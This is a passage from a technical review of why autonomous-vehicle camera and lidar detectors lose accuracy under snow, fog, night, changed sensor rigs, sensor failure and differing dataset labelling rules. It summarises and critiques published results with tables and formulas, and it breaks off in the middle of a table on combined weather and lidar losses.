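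Heavier snowfall can coincide with better detection. Yang and Bos tested five detectors trained on KITTI's clear-weather scenes on 2,050 winter scans from Michigan, grouped by the number of snow points in the air. All five scored higher in heavier snow. The falling snow still hurt detection, since deleting the snow points raised AP by 6.7% on average. But cars in heavier snow returned more lidar points, with a correlation of 0.82 between snowfall and points per car, although they were not significantly closer to the sensor.

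Yang and Bos attribute this to the snow lying on the cars, which makes them bigger. Shiny paint reflects a slanting beam away from the lidar, while the rough white snow covering it sends some of the light back. They have not yet tested whether pedestrians also become easier to detect. Their data contain only snowy scenes, so they compare light and heavy snow, which does not show that snow is better than clear weather. The result does make them sceptical of an earlier analysis that reported losses of up to 50% in heavy snow, because that analysis pooled recordings from different lidars.

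### Fog, night, rain and snow on camera

The largest measured drops are in semantic segmentation, in which a model assigns every pixel of a camera image to a class such as road, sidewalk or person. The usual score is mIoU, the pixel-level IoU averaged over the classes. *ACDC* (2021) tested HRNet, a segmentation network, on images taken in fog, at night, in rain and in snow. After training on Cityscapes, a dataset of street scenes in normal conditions, HRNet scored 80.4 on Cityscapes and 35.3 on the ACDC images. The table compares HRNet trained on Cityscapes with HRNet trained on the ACDC images.

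| HRNet trained on | Fog | Night | Rain | Snow | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes | 38.4 | 20.6 | 44.8 | 35.1 | 35.3 |
| Fog, night, rain and snow images | 74.7 | 65.3 | 77.7 | 76.3 | 75.0 |

Training on images from the new conditions recovered most of the loss, so the images still contained most of the information the network needed. Adding them to the training data did not reduce performance in normal conditions. A version trained on both datasets scored 81.2 on Cityscapes and 74.8 on the new images.

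Night was the hardest condition for both versions, so short winter days are a problem even in clear weather. A vehicle that takes commuters to and from work in daylight in June may make both trips in the dark in December.

The two datasets also come from different places, and results for another network, DeepLabv3+, suggest that this matters. It scored 42.0 on the snowy images after training on Cityscapes and 70.5 after training on snow. Training only on the rainy images from *ACDC* raised its score on snow to 63.5, closing three quarters of the gap without any snowy training images. Rain and snow may share visual features that help the network, or the rainy images may have helped because they came from the same dataset as the snowy ones.

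The errors for individual classes are consistent with how each condition changes the image. With a separate DeepLabv3+ model trained for each condition, the scores for people and bicycles were lowest in fog, where distant objects lose contrast. The scores for road and sidewalk were lowest in snow, which makes the two look alike.

### Where simulated weather misleads

Ordinary recordings contain little fog. *ACDC* reports only 23 foggy images among 10,000 in BDD100K, a large dataset of American dashcam video. Many studies therefore add bad weather to clear recordings or generate whole scenes by computer. This also makes it possible to change only the weather. *FogDrive* (2026), for example, provides each simulated scene in clear air and at three fixed levels of visibility, which nobody could arrange on a public road.

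Simulated snow usually includes the flakes in the air but not settled snow. According to Yang and Bos, such simulations typically predict that detection gets steadily worse as snowfall increases, but their real scans showed the opposite trend.

Removing snow by computer is also an unreliable way to produce realistic clear-weather scans. Tang and colleagues used a learned filter, LiSnowNet, to remove the snow from their scans and trained a detector on the result. In real clear weather, the detector scored 68.8, about the same as one trained on the unfiltered snowy scans (69.2) and well below one trained on real clear scans (73.5).

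Simulated fog may be too mild. *Improving Batch Normalization with Test-Time Adaptation for Robust Object Detection in Self-Driving* (Liao, Qi and colleagues, 2026) tested BEVFormer, a camera-based 3D detector, on nuScenes images with artificial fog. Its nuScenes detection score, which runs from 0 to 1, fell only 5%, from 0.491 in the lightest fog to 0.466 in the densest. Artificial darkness lowered the score much more, from 0.401 at the mildest level to 0.227 at the most severe.

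In the real fog of *ACDC*, by contrast, HRNet trained on Cityscapes scored only about half as high as HRNet trained on bad conditions. The two experiments used different tasks, and only the *ACDC* one involved a change of place, so comparing them does not measure the simulation's error. Still, the BEVFormer result is weak evidence that a camera system will cope with real fog.

### A calendar example

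Suppose a developer records in Aalborg, in northern Denmark, from May through August, and plans to operate there all year. For *Seasons in Drift*, Nikolov, Philipsen and colleagues (2021) monitored the city's harbour front with a fixed thermal camera and logged the weather. The table shows their averages for four months, and the mid-month sun height and day length calculated from the city's latitude of 57° north.

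| Month | Average temperature | Average solar radiation | Sun's height at noon | Daylight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | −0.5 °C | 24 W/m² | 12° | 7 hours |
| March | 3.8 °C | 99 W/m² | 31° | 12 hours |
| June | 16.4 °C | 256 W/m² | 56° | 18 hours |
| August | 16.9 °C | 198 W/m² | 47° | 15 hours |

On the last day of the campaign, the noon sun is still 41° above the horizon and the day lasts about 14 hours. In late December, the sun never rises above 10° and the day lasts less than seven hours. The summer recordings will include some darkness and some low sun in the early morning and late evening, but no low sun in midday traffic, no bare trees and no snow-covered roads.

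More driving in the same four months makes the summer estimate more precise and leaves the rest of the year unknown. If wₘ is the share of the year's driving that falls in month m, and eₘ is the model's error rate in that month, the error rate for the year is

e = Σ wₘ eₘ.

Suppose a vehicle drives the same amount every month and misses 2% of pedestrians in tests run over four summer months. The standard error of that miss rate is 0.44 percentage points with 1,000 independent test cases and 0.044 with 100,000. But the annual rate also depends on the other eight months. If the miss rate in those months is also 2%, the annual rate is 2%. If it is 8%, the annual rate is 6%. Without further assumptions, the summer tests are compatible with any annual rate from about 0.7% to 67%, and a hundred times as much summer testing would barely narrow that range.

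Extra training data from the same period also has limited value. In a 2022 competition described in *ChaLearn LAP Seasons in Drift Challenge*, teams trained detectors on a day, a week or a month of February images from the Aalborg camera and tested them on other months. Extending the training data from a week to a month helped less than extending it from a day to a week, and made little difference for June to September. One of the two leading teams used only the week's data even when it had the whole month's, because the rest brought no improvement. Data from new periods did help. When Nikolov and colleagues added training images from times when they detected a change, later performance improved by 25% on average.

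Thermal images probably exaggerate the effect of the seasons, because a person who looks brighter than the cold ground in winter can look darker than the warm ground in summer. But the Canadian lidar results show a similar limit. When Tang and colleagues added automatically labelled frames from the same clear drives, the clear-weather detector's score in snow rose from 64.2 to 67.9. The same treatment raised the snow-trained detector's score to 70.8. More data improved both detectors but narrowed the gap between them only from 3.2 points to 2.9.

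A large number of winter frames can still cover little winter weather. CADC has 7,000 labelled lidar frames, but they come from three days. Frames from one drive share the same snowfall, much of the same traffic and the same dirt on the sensors, so they are weak evidence of how the next storm will differ. In a mild winter, the developer may get only a few snowy days and have to wait a year for more. Giving those days extra weight can correct their share of the data, but it cannot add kinds of snow that the vehicle never drove in.

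## What happens when cameras or lidars are changed or moved?

Installing the same software in a different car changes the sensor rig, even in the same city and season. A small car's windscreen is lower than an SUV's, a truck needs its cameras in different places, and new vehicle generations often have new lenses or lidars.

### From pixels to positions

A multi-camera detector has to convert pixels into positions around the car. It relies on calibration, the numbers that describe each camera. The intrinsics, collected in a matrix K, contain the focal length and the image centre in pixels. The extrinsics are the camera's position t and orientation R on the vehicle. If p = (u, v, 1) stands for the pixel in column u and row v, the object at that pixel is at

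X = t + z R K⁻¹ p.

Calibration supplies everything in this formula except the depth z, which the network has to estimate. BEVDet, a widely used detector, estimates depths for each pixel and places the pixel's features at those depths along its ray. BEVFormer instead starts from a fixed grid of points around the car, calculates where each point would appear in each image, and collects the features there. PETR adds an encoding of three-dimensional position to the image features, and the network learns how to use it.

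The road surface gives the network a strong clue to depth. For a level camera at height h above flat ground, Li, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *UniDrive*, use the relation

z = f h / (v − c),

where f is the focal length and v − c is how many pixels the point lies below the image centre. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels and a camera 1.6 m above the road, a tyre that touches the ground 40 pixels below the centre is 40 m away. If the camera is only 1.1 m high, the same pixel is 27.5 m away.

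A network trained on one rig can memorise that row 40 means 40 m, because nothing in its training data conflicts with this. Calibration never varies in that data, so the network can fit the data without using it. Klinghoffer, Philion and colleagues (2023) observed this in *Towards Viewpoint Robustness in Bird’s Eye View Segmentation*. Their network received the camera's position and orientation as input, but these values were identical in every simulated training image, and the network learned to ignore them.

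### Small moves of one camera

Klinghoffer and colleagues were among the first to measure how much a changed viewpoint reduces performance in this kind of task. In their main experiment, they trained the same type of network on real recordings to draw a map of the surroundings from a single front camera, then tested it in a simulator with the camera tilted or moved. The table shows the IoU between the predicted and true maps.

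| Change to the camera | New calibration supplied | Old calibration supplied | Trained on re-rendered images |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.170 | 0.170 | – |
| Pitch −10° | 0.014 | 0.078 | 0.165 |
| Pitch −5° | 0.037 | 0.141 | 0.161 |
| Pitch +5° | 0.016 | 0.076 | 0.173 |
| 1.5 m along the car | 0.017 | 0.156 | 0.174 |
| 0.2 m in height | 0.094 | 0.175 | 0.177 |
| 0.8 m in height | 0.003 | 0.170 | 0.214 |

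The network failed almost completely in five of the six cases when given the correct new calibration. It did far better with the old, now incorrect calibration, and after a change in height it scored as well as before. Much of the loss therefore came from the network's response to unfamiliar calibration values rather than from the changed images. The network had learned to use calibration because real values vary slightly between vehicles, but only within that narrow range.

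The last column shows a remedy. The researchers estimated the depth of each training image, re-rendered a quarter to a half of the images from the new viewpoint, and retrained the network. The average IoU rose by 14.7 points, from 3.0 to 17.7 on a scale of 100, which recovered essentially the whole loss. Their abstract understates this as a recovery of 14.7% of the lost IoU. However, the starting score was low because they had trained the network on real images and tested it on simulated ones. They also reported the best of three training mixtures for each viewpoint, which makes the recovery look somewhat better than a developer could expect.

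### From an SUV to a small car

Moving a whole set of cameras to a different car can lower the detection score by a third or more, depending on the detector. Embacher, Holtz and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Rendering for Sensor Adaptation in 3D Object Detection*, mounted two sets of six cameras on one simulated vehicle, one placed as is typical on an SUV and the other 50 cm lower and closer together, as on a subcompact car. Both sets had the same lenses and recorded the same traffic, so only the viewpoint differed.

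The table shows mAP on the small car's images for detectors trained on the small car's own images, on the SUV's images, or on SUV recordings re-rendered from the small car's viewpoint.

| Detector | Small car | SUV | Re-rendered | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DETR3D | 46.1 | 29.7 | 43.1 | 82% |
| PETR | 43.6 | 14.9 | 35.1 | 70% |
| StreamPETR | 52.7 | 17.3 | 44.8 | 78% |
| BEVDet | 41.9 | 29.4 | 29.5 | 1% |
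| BEVFormer, single frame | 56.6 | 48.8 | 50.6 | 23% |
| BEVFormer | 61.1 | 50.8 | 52.1 | 13% |

The two versions of BEVFormer lost 8 and 10 points. Embacher and colleagues think its grid limits the loss because the grid stays in place when the cameras move. The first three detectors refine a guess about each object's position in several steps, which they seem to have learned for one viewpoint. StreamPETR's average position error doubled, from 0.61 m to 1.22 m.

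The re-rendered images came from neural models, one trained for each recorded scene, that generated what the lower cameras would have recorded. The existing labels remain valid because they are boxes in three-dimensional space. Using these images cut the average loss from 18.5 to 7.8 points.

Training on re-rendered images did not help BEVDet. In a control experiment, BEVDet trained on images re-rendered from the SUV's own viewpoint scored only 24.6 on the original SUV images, against 44.2 after training on the originals. The other detectors lost 4 to 6 points in the same check. BEVDet apparently depends on image details that rendering alters, so re-rendering introduced a second shift about as damaging as the first. Developers should run this check before trusting re-rendered data, and it needs no recordings from the new car.

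Training each scene model also takes about an hour and a half of computing, or roughly 1,000 hours for the study's 700 training scenes. The study applied the method only to simulated recordings.

### Fourteen rigs in the same scenes

Bader, Eberhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Cross-Rig Generalization in Automotive Perception*, varied the rig much more widely, simulating the same 115 traffic scenes under 14 rigs with identical weather and movements. The base rig had eight cameras on an SUV, each with a 65° field of view. Five variants changed one property each: the cameras' orientation, their position, their field of view (to 90°), or their number (to six or ten). The other eight rigs differed in several ways at once, with four to ten cameras on SUVs, sports cars, a fire engine and a heavy truck.

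The researchers trained four detectors, BEVDet, BEVFusion, Fast-BEV and PETR, using cameras only. They measured the relative loss in moving from rig A to rig B as

loss(A → B) = [mAP(A → A) − mAP(A → B)] / mAP(A → A).

BEVDet, BEVFusion and PETR lost nearly all of their score when the field of view differed from that in training. Fast-BEV and PETR had similar drops on the fire engine and the truck. BEVDet and BEVFusion transferred better after training on the more varied rigs.

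The likely cause is the focal-length error described earlier. All the images are 1,280 pixels wide, so widening the view from 65° to 90° shortens the focal length from about 1,005 to 640 pixels. A car 30 m away then looks 47 m away.

These percentages are hard to interpret for two reasons. First, the detectors were weak even on the rigs they were trained on, with average mAP between 0.090 for Fast-BEV and 0.163 for BEVFusion, so a large percentage loss can be a small drop in mAP. Second, the formula compares each score with the score on the training rig, although some rigs are harder than others. In Embacher and colleagues' results, detectors trained and tested on the small car scored about 3 points lower than those trained and tested on the SUV, probably because other cars block more of the view from lower cameras.

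### Can calibration data predict the loss?

Bader and colleagues also propose a measure, Rig Contrastive Distance, that ranks rig changes by difficulty using calibration data alone. For camera i on rig A and camera j on rig B, they define a cost

C(i, j) = λₜ ‖tᵢ − tⱼ‖ + λᵣ d(rᵢ, rⱼ) + λ_f |fᵢ − fⱼ|,

where t is position, r is orientation, d is the angle between two orientations, and f here means field of view. They pair the cameras so that the total cost is as small as possible, average the cost over the M pairs, and add a penalty for a different number of cameras N:

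RigCD(A, B) = α · (1/M) Σ C(i, j) + (1 − α) · |N_A − N_B| / max(N_A, N_B).

They fitted α and the weights λ to the losses among the base rig and its five variants, then checked whether the distance correctly ranked transfers between the other rigs. A rank correlation of 1 means a perfect ordering, and 0 means no relation. The table also shows the correlation with one weight set to zero.

| Detector | Weight on position (λₜ) | Weight on field of view (λ_f) | Correlation on unseen rigs | Without position | Without field of view |
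|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BEVDet | 2.43 | 0.23 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.33 |
| BEVFusion | 2.18 | 0.29 | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.33 |
| PETR | 2.28 | 0.11 | 0.80 | 0.22 | 0.79 |
| Fast-BEV | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.68 |

Field of view appears to matter more than camera position for BEVDet and BEVFusion. Bader and colleagues conclude that position matters most because it has the largest weight, but their formula uses raw units, apparently metres for position and degrees for field of view, so the weights are not comparable. With BEVDet's weights, moving every camera by half a metre adds 1.2 to the average cost, while widening every lens from 65° to 90° adds 5.7. When Bader and colleagues tested removing each weight, the ranking for BEVDet and BEVFusion hardly changed without position but lost more than half its correlation without field of view. Position was decisive only for PETR.

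The fit for Fast-BEV appears to have failed, because its three weights and a separate scale factor are all exactly 1.000, as if the fitting procedure had never changed its starting values. With these weights, a degree of field of view counts as much as a metre of displacement, so field of view outweighs everything else. When the researchers fitted one set of weights to all four detectors together, Fast-BEV's correlation rose to 0.59, and the other detectors' correlations were between 0.68 and 0.74.

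So the distance is a useful guide to which of several new rigs will probably be hardest, and so which to test first. It does not reliably predict the size of the loss, as Bader and colleagues acknowledge. It also does not account for lens distortion, colour response and everything else that calibration leaves out.

In a last experiment, they trained BEVFusion on a mixture of six rigs, with no more data in total than for a single rig, and tested it on three others. They report changes of −38%, −71% and −48% relative to detectors trained on those three rigs. By their formula, negative numbers are gains, which would mean that the detector trained on the mixture beat the others by up to 71%. They almost certainly switched signs and mean losses, since they add that the mixture did not surpass the best single-rig transfers. On that reading, the detector reached 62%, 29% and 52% of the scores of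 detectors trained on the test rigs. The mixture did improve the average transfer, but training on six rigs was not enough to assume that a detector will work on a seventh.

### How many points a lidar puts on a car

A lidar measures depth directly, so a new lidar does not create the camera's ambiguity about distance. It does change how many points land on each object and where they fall. If neighbouring beams are Δθ apart vertically and the lidar fires every Δφ horizontally, with both angles in radians, an upright surface of height H and width W at distance R receives about

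n = (H / RΔθ) × (W / RΔφ) = HW / (R² Δθ Δφ)

points. Doubling the distance therefore leaves a quarter of the points.

Take the rear of a car 1.5 m high and 1.8 m wide, and three hypothetical lidars that fire every 0.2° horizontally.

| Lidar | Vertical spacing | Points at 30 m | Points at 60 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 beams over 25° | 0.4° | 123 | 31 |
| 32 beams over 25° | 0.8° | 62 | 15 |
| 32 beams over 40° | 1.3° | 38 | 9 |

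Going from 64 beams to 32 halves the number of points on a car, and spreading the remaining beams over a taller field of view removes 38% of the rest. A detector trained on the 64-beam lidar then gets as few points from a car 30 m away as it used to get from one 54 m away. At 60 m, the 32-beam lidar places only one row of points on the car, which gives almost no information about its height. Studies that delete beams from KITTI recordings measure how this thinning affects detection.

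Lidars also differ in scan pattern. Many space their beams closely around the horizon and widely below it, so two 64-beam devices can place very different numbers of points on the same distant car. Others scan only a sector in front of the vehicle.

Mounting height barely affects the number of lidar points on an upright surface that stays in the field of view, but it changes which surfaces the beams reach. For example, a 64-beam lidar mounted 1.8 m high places at most one row of points on a flat car roof that is 10 m away, 1.5 m high and 2 m long. Mounted 3 m high, on a truck, it places three or four rows. Airborne lidars are the extreme case. They record mainly roofs and other horizontal surfaces, whereas a vehicle's lidar records mainly walls, as Zhao, Gao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Cross-view Domain Generalization via Geometric Consistency for LiDAR Semantic Segmentation*.

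### Moving the lidar

In one of the five tracks of the RoboSense Challenge, a 2025 robotics competition, teams had to detect objects in simulated data from lidars in varying positions. *The RoboSense Challenge* (Kong, Xie and colleagues, 2026) reports an mAP of 0.605 for the organisers' baseline and 0.784 for the winner. The gain is 18 points, or 30% of the baseline, though the paper calls it an 18% relative improvement.

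The team Point Loom reduced how much a detector's score drops when sensor placement varies. The baseline scored 87.9 with fixed placements and 63.0 with variable ones, a gap of 24.9 points. Point Loom's version scored 90.4 and 74.6, a gap of 15.8. Both scores are needed because a generally better detector would score higher on variable placements even if it were just as sensitive to placement. The team merged several successive scans into a denser point cloud, trained on data from several placements, and averaged predictions over altered copies of each scan.

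Another team, Smartqiu, reported separate results for the first two steps. Merging scans raised its score from 0.605 to 0.729, and mixing placements then added only 0.014. Sparse point clouds may therefore have been a larger problem than unfamiliar placements, although the gain from each step could depend on the order in which the team added them.

The winning team, LRP, addressed the lidar counterpart of the memorised pixel row. A detector can learn that cars occur at certain coordinates relative to the sensor, a shortcut that fails once the sensor moves. LRP described each small cluster of points by its centre and spread instead of by absolute coordinates, which pushes the network to recognise shapes. Beyond 30 m, where points are too sparse for this, it used an ordinary detector. The competition ranked teams by mAP, which did not reflect LRP's poor estimates of heading and speed. Its average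 heading error was 1.33 radians (76°), slightly worse than the baseline's, and its average speed error was 2.6 m/s, compared with 0.6 m/s for Point Loom. A planner needs both heading and speed to predict where another vehicle will go.

### A failed sensor is a different problem

After a planned rig change, every sensor works and engineers can measure the new calibration in advance. A sensor failure instead removes information, often without warning, while the rest of the rig stays as it was in training. *Can BEV Perception Gracefully Degrade under Sensor Failures?* (Zhang, Wang and Zuo, 2026) studies detectors that combine cameras and lidar. Without lidar data, the standard versions fell to 0.0 mAP, even though all the cameras still worked. The researchers added a camera-only pathway and blanked out either the cameras or the lidar in half of the training samples. The best detector trained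 this way reached 34.7 mAP without lidar.

This kind of training prepares a network to work with fewer sensors. It includes no new viewpoints, so good results after a simulated sensor failure are not evidence that the model will work on another vehicle.

A camera knocked out of alignment still delivers good images, but the stored calibration no longer describes its viewpoint. In the earlier example, the camera is 1.6 m above the road, and the tyre of a car 40 m away appears 40 pixels below the image centre. If the camera tilts down by one degree, the tyre moves to about 22 pixels below the centre, and the old calibration puts the car at 71 m. A new calibration would correct the geometry, but a network that has memorised its training rig would also need retraining.

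### Designs that do not depend on one rig

One approach converts every rig's images to a common format before the detector receives them. Li and colleagues' UniDrive does this with a set of virtual cameras:

1. For each pixel of a virtual camera, assume that it shows a point on flat ground.
2. If that point would be farther away than a set limit, place it on a curved surface at the limit instead.
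3. Calculate where the real cameras would see the point and copy the colour from there.
4. Where several real cameras cover the point, blend their colours.

The detector then works with the same virtual cameras on every car. Li and colleagues report only minor losses across simulated rigs. However, the ground assumption is wrong for anything that rises above the road. From a camera 1.6 m high, the ray through a point 1 m up on a car 20 m away meets the ground at 53 m, so the conversion can misplace the upper part of the car when the virtual camera's position differs from the real one's. Kuang, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *CoIn3D*, object to this distortion and to the loss of resolution.

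CoIn3D instead leaves the images unchanged and gives the network the calibration in a more usable form. An object covers k² times as many pixels when the focal length is k times as long, so CoIn3D divides the image features by the square of the focal length. For every pixel, it also gives the network the distance at which the pixel's ray would meet the ground, how quickly that distance changes from row to row, and the ray's position and direction. During training, it generates extra images from randomly chosen camera rigs, so the calibration varies and training encourages the network to use it.

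The table shows mAP for vehicles within 50 m, with BEVDepth as the underlying detector.

| Move | Source-only | CoIn3D | Target-trained | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nuScenes to Waymo | 0.040 | 0.381 | 0.552 | 67% |
| Waymo to nuScenes | 0.032 | 0.349 | 0.475 | 72% |
| nuScenes to Lyft | 0.112 | 0.375 | 0.602 | 54% |
| Lyft to nuScenes | 0.102 | 0.303 | 0.475 | 54% |

These are real recordings, and CoIn3D used no images from the target dataset. Most of the recovery came from correcting for focal length. For the move from nuScenes to Waymo, mAP was only 0.041 with the generated images alone. Adding the focal-length correction raised it to 0.332, and adding the other three kinds of information raised it to 0.381. This supports the view that many camera detectors fail more because of a change of lens than a change of position.

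A detector that tolerates one kind of rig change may fail under another. BEVFormer coped well with the move from an SUV to a small car, where the lenses stayed the same. But in Kuang and colleagues' tests, a small version of it scored only 0.054 after moving from nuScenes to Waymo, and 0.249 with CoIn3D.

CoIn3D still left between 28% and 46% of the gap open, partly because the datasets also come from different cities and follow different labelling rules. Separating the effect of the cameras from these other differences on real roads would require one vehicle carrying two complete camera rigs at once, and Embacher and colleagues found no public dataset recorded that way.

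## Which cause accounts for the drop when several change together?

Public datasets differ in many ways, so it is easy to blame a drop between two of them on the wrong cause. In *ReaLiTy and LADS*, Anand, Lohani and colleagues (2026) trained a detector on KITTI's clear German scenes and tested it on the snowy Canadian scans of CADC. It scored 6.8 AP for cars, compared with 47.9 when trained on CADC. They attribute the difference to snow, but the streets, cars and lidar also differed.

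When Tang and colleagues compared clear and snowy training data from the same vehicle and mostly the same roads, the gap on CADC's snow was 3.2 points, compared with 41 in the other study. The two studies used different detectors and scoring rules, but these are unlikely to explain so large a difference, so most of the 41 points probably came from causes other than snow.

Anand and colleagues also changed the weather alone by adding simulated snow to the KITTI scans. After retraining on these scans, the detector scored 28.4, closing 53% of the gap. But simulated snow removes points and weakens echoes, which makes a scan from KITTI's 64-beam lidar more like one from CADC's 32-beam lidar, so part of the gain may come from reducing the sensor difference. The simulated camera rigs described earlier avoid this problem because both the old and the new condition are simulated.

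### Nine detectors and six moves

*An Empirical Study of the Generalization Ability of Lidar 3D Object Detectors* (Eskandar, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tested nine lidar detectors on six moves and sorted the moves by their main cause. The table gives the lowest and highest AP among the nine detectors, without any adaptation. Kirkland is a set of rainy recordings from Kirkland, Washington.

| Move | Main change | Cars | Pedestrians |
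|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI, 64 to 32 beams | Resolution | 70–78 | 36–57 |
| KITTI, 64 to 16 beams | Resolution | 44–56 | 15–27 |
| Waymo to KITTI | Location | 5–21 | 28–55 |
| Waymo to nuScenes | Location and resolution | 12–21 | 0–7 |
| nuScenes to KITTI | Location and resolution | 0–29 | 0–27 |
| Waymo to Kirkland | Weather | 19–54 | 6–31 |

These scores can't be used to rank the causes, because some test sets are harder than others. PV-RCNN, one of the nine, scored only 37.9 for cars on nuScenes even after training on it. The sorting by cause is also approximate, because the move from Waymo to KITTI counts as a change of location but also changes the lidar's vertical field of view.

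Comparing object classes within a single change of dataset is more informative. When moved from Waymo to KITTI, every detector did worse on cars than on pedestrians, although pedestrians are smaller and usually harder to detect. Pedestrians are about the same size in Germany and the United States, but cars are not. The scoring rules exaggerate the contrast, since KITTI requires an IoU of 0.7 for cars and only 0.5 for pedestrians.

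The choice of detector mattered less than moving to a different dataset. VOTR-TSD, which combines a transformer with features of individual lidar points, had the highest average for cars, at 41.3, and the worst detector averaged 29.4. But when trained on Waymo and tested on KITTI, VOTR-TSD scored only 15.8 for cars.

### Fewer beams on the same streets

Deleting beams from existing scans changes the resolution but not the streets, weather or labels. When Eskandar and colleagues cut KITTI from 64 beams to 16, PV-RCNN scored 54.1 for cars, compared with 72.7 for a version trained on 16-beam scans. For pedestrians, the scores were 27.1 and 53.1.

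Randomly deleting beams during training closed about 94% of both gaps, but this training reproduced the test condition exactly. When models trained on Waymo were tested on nuScenes, where the lidar also spreads its beams over a taller field of view, the same method closed only 21% of the gap for cars. Deleting beams therefore simulates only part of the change to a different lidar.

A cleaner test needs two real lidars recording the same traffic. For *Understanding the Domain Gap in LiDAR Object Detection Networks* (2022), Richter, Faion and colleagues mounted 64-beam and 32-beam lidars on one car and drove 7,800 km through 33 cities in six European countries. They published only relative scores, which the table converts to a common scale where a detector trained on 64-beam data and tested on 32-beam data scores 100.

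| Trained on | Tested on 64 beams | Tested on 32 beams |
|---|---|---|
| 64 beams | 125 | 100 |
| 32 beams | about 117 | 106 |

Replacing the 64-beam lidar with a sparser one lowers performance by 25 points on this scale, and retraining on the new lidar's data recovers only 6 of them. The other 19 points are lost because the new lidar is sparser, and no adaptation to its data would be expected to recover them. When the sparser lidar is replaced with the 64-beam one, the detector improves by 11% before any retraining. Eskandar and colleagues found the same asymmetry, since all nine of their detectors trained on 16 beams did better when tested on 64.

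The number of points on an object explains only part of the drop. The detector trained on 64 beams found half of the objects that returned 62 points to its own lidar, but with the other lidar it reached that rate only at 98 points. It had apparently learned the pattern of the points as well as their density.

### Changing three numbers in a detector

Another way to find a cause is to correct one part of the detector and leave the rest unchanged. Many lidar detectors use anchors, template boxes of a fixed size that the network places throughout the scene and then shifts and stretches to fit each object. Eskandar and colleagues trained a detector called SECOND on Waymo's cars and tested it on KITTI. Changing only the anchor's length, width and height, without retraining the network, raised AP for cars from 16.4 to 66.8.

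They tuned one dimension at a time, keeping the value that gave the best score on KITTI's labels. In one example, AP started at 11.1 with an anchor of 3.9 × 1.6 × 1.56 m. Shortening the anchor to 3.6 m raised AP to 24.6, then narrowing it to 1.3 m raised AP to 65.0, and reducing its height to 1.5 m raised AP to 68.2.

A detector that could not recognise German cars would not gain 50 points from a change to its anchor's three dimensions, so the result supports Wang and colleagues' diagnosis that the boxes had the wrong size. But the tuned anchor is 1.3 m wide, narrower than almost any German car, and probably offsets the stretching that the network had learned on American cars. Smaller anchors also worked best for detectors trained on nuScenes and tested on Waymo, even though Waymo's cars are slightly larger, so tuning must correct something besides car size.

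The gain was small where car size was not the main problem. From Waymo to nuScenes, which have cars of similar size, SECOND's score rose only from 18.7 to 21.3. The gain also depended on the detector. From Waymo to KITTI, PV-RCNN reached only 40.9. Because the tuning needs labels from the target domain, Eskandar and colleagues present it as a way to diagnose the drop rather than to prepare for an unknown place.

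Random object scaling, which *ST3D* introduced, needs no target labels. It enlarges or shrinks the labelled cars at random during training, so the detector learns to handle many sizes. It raised SECOND's score from 16.4 to 41.9 on KITTI, but lowered it from 18.7 to 14.1 on nuScenes and from 57.4 to 49.0 on Waymo itself.

### Does clear-weather data prepare a detector for rain?

Eskandar and colleagues found that, on the Kirkland recordings, detectors trained on Waymo's clear scenes did as well as or better than the same detectors trained on Kirkland's rainy scenes, especially for pedestrians. They conclude that objects in rain are hard to recognise regardless of training.

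The amount of data is a more likely explanation for much of this. Waymo's training set has 4.7 million labelled cars and 2.2 million pedestrians, while Kirkland's has 312,000 and 21,000. The study used a fifth of Waymo's data, which would still contain about 3 times as many cars and 21 times as many pedestrians as Kirkland's. Clear-weather training had its largest advantage for pedestrians, where the imbalance was greatest. However, adding the rainy scenes to the clear ones lowered PV-RCNN's scores by about a point, which favours the researchers' reading.

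Later studies, by contrast, found that training on data from bad weather improves detection in that weather. Tang and colleagues used equal numbers of labels and found that detection in snow improved as the share of snowy training data rose, up to about 75%. On Kent and colleagues' Michigan loop, the detector trained in rain did better in rain than the one trained in clear weather. The 2024 result is best read as evidence that a large clear-weather dataset can beat a small rainy one, and it is a poor reason to stop collecting data in rain.

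Yang and Bos tried to separate the causes by fitting a second model that used the properties of each car and scene to predict whether a detector would find the car. In their Michigan data, distance and the number of lidar points on the car carried 40–50% of the weight in these predictions, and snowfall less than 3%. Snow lying on a car adds lidar points, so the point count includes part of snow's effect, and snow may matter more than its own weight indicates.

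### Drops that come from the labels

A detector can also lose points for following the labelling rules of its training data when the test data uses different ones. *MDT3D* (Soum-Fontez, Deschaud and Goulette, 2023) compares KITTI with ONCE, a dataset from Chinese cities. KITTI's cyclist boxes include the rider and have an average height of 1.7 m, while ONCE's contain only the bicycle and average 1.3 m.

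Suppose a detector predicts a box the size of KITTI's average cyclist (1.8 × 0.6 × 1.7 m) for a cyclist whose labelled box is the ONCE average (2.1 × 0.8 × 1.3 m). If both boxes are centred on the same spot on the road, their IoU is 0.54, barely above the usual threshold of 0.5 for cyclists. If the predicted box is also placed 10 cm too high, the IoU falls to 0.48 and the cyclist counts as missed.

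The study does not measure how much of the drop comes from the difference in labelling rules. A detector trained on KITTI scored 2.4 for two-wheelers on ONCE, where one trained on ONCE scored 74.8. In the opposite direction, the ONCE-trained detector scored 40.1 on KITTI, close to the 42.4 of one trained on KITTI. The labelling rules differ by the same amount in both directions, so they can't by themselves explain a collapse in only one. KITTI also has very few cyclists, 0.2 per scan against 6.3 in ONCE.

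As a remedy, Soum-Fontez and colleagues merged the classes of three datasets, trained on all three and tested on the fourth. This raised mAP on ONCE to 38.2, from 28.8 with the best single training dataset. On Waymo, mAP was only 6.4, compared with 13.0 from training on ONCE alone.

Datasets also differ in how they label objects other than cyclists. *Transferring Labels to Solve Annotation Mismatches Across Object Detection Datasets* (Liao, Acuna and colleagues, 2024) points out that Waymo's annotators box only the visible part of an object in an image, while annotators for nuImages, a dataset related to nuScenes, also estimate the hidden part. Waymo also leaves out parked bicycles, which nuImages labels. Using a network to convert one dataset's labels to the other's style before training improved detection by 1.9 mAP on average. *Bridging Annotation Gaps* (Kennerley, 2025) reports gains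 of up to 4.8 AP with a similar method.

Those gains measure the harm of mixing labeling rules in training, not how much of a drop between datasets comes from different rules rather than worse detection. To measure that, a developer could relabel a sample of target scenes under the source rules and score the same detector against both sets of labels.

### Why separate losses do not add up

Suppose a developer measures that snow alone lowers a detector's AP by 5 points and a new lidar alone also lowers it by 5, but the two together lower it by 20.

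| | Clear weather | Snow |
|---|---|---|
| Old lidar | 70 | 65 |
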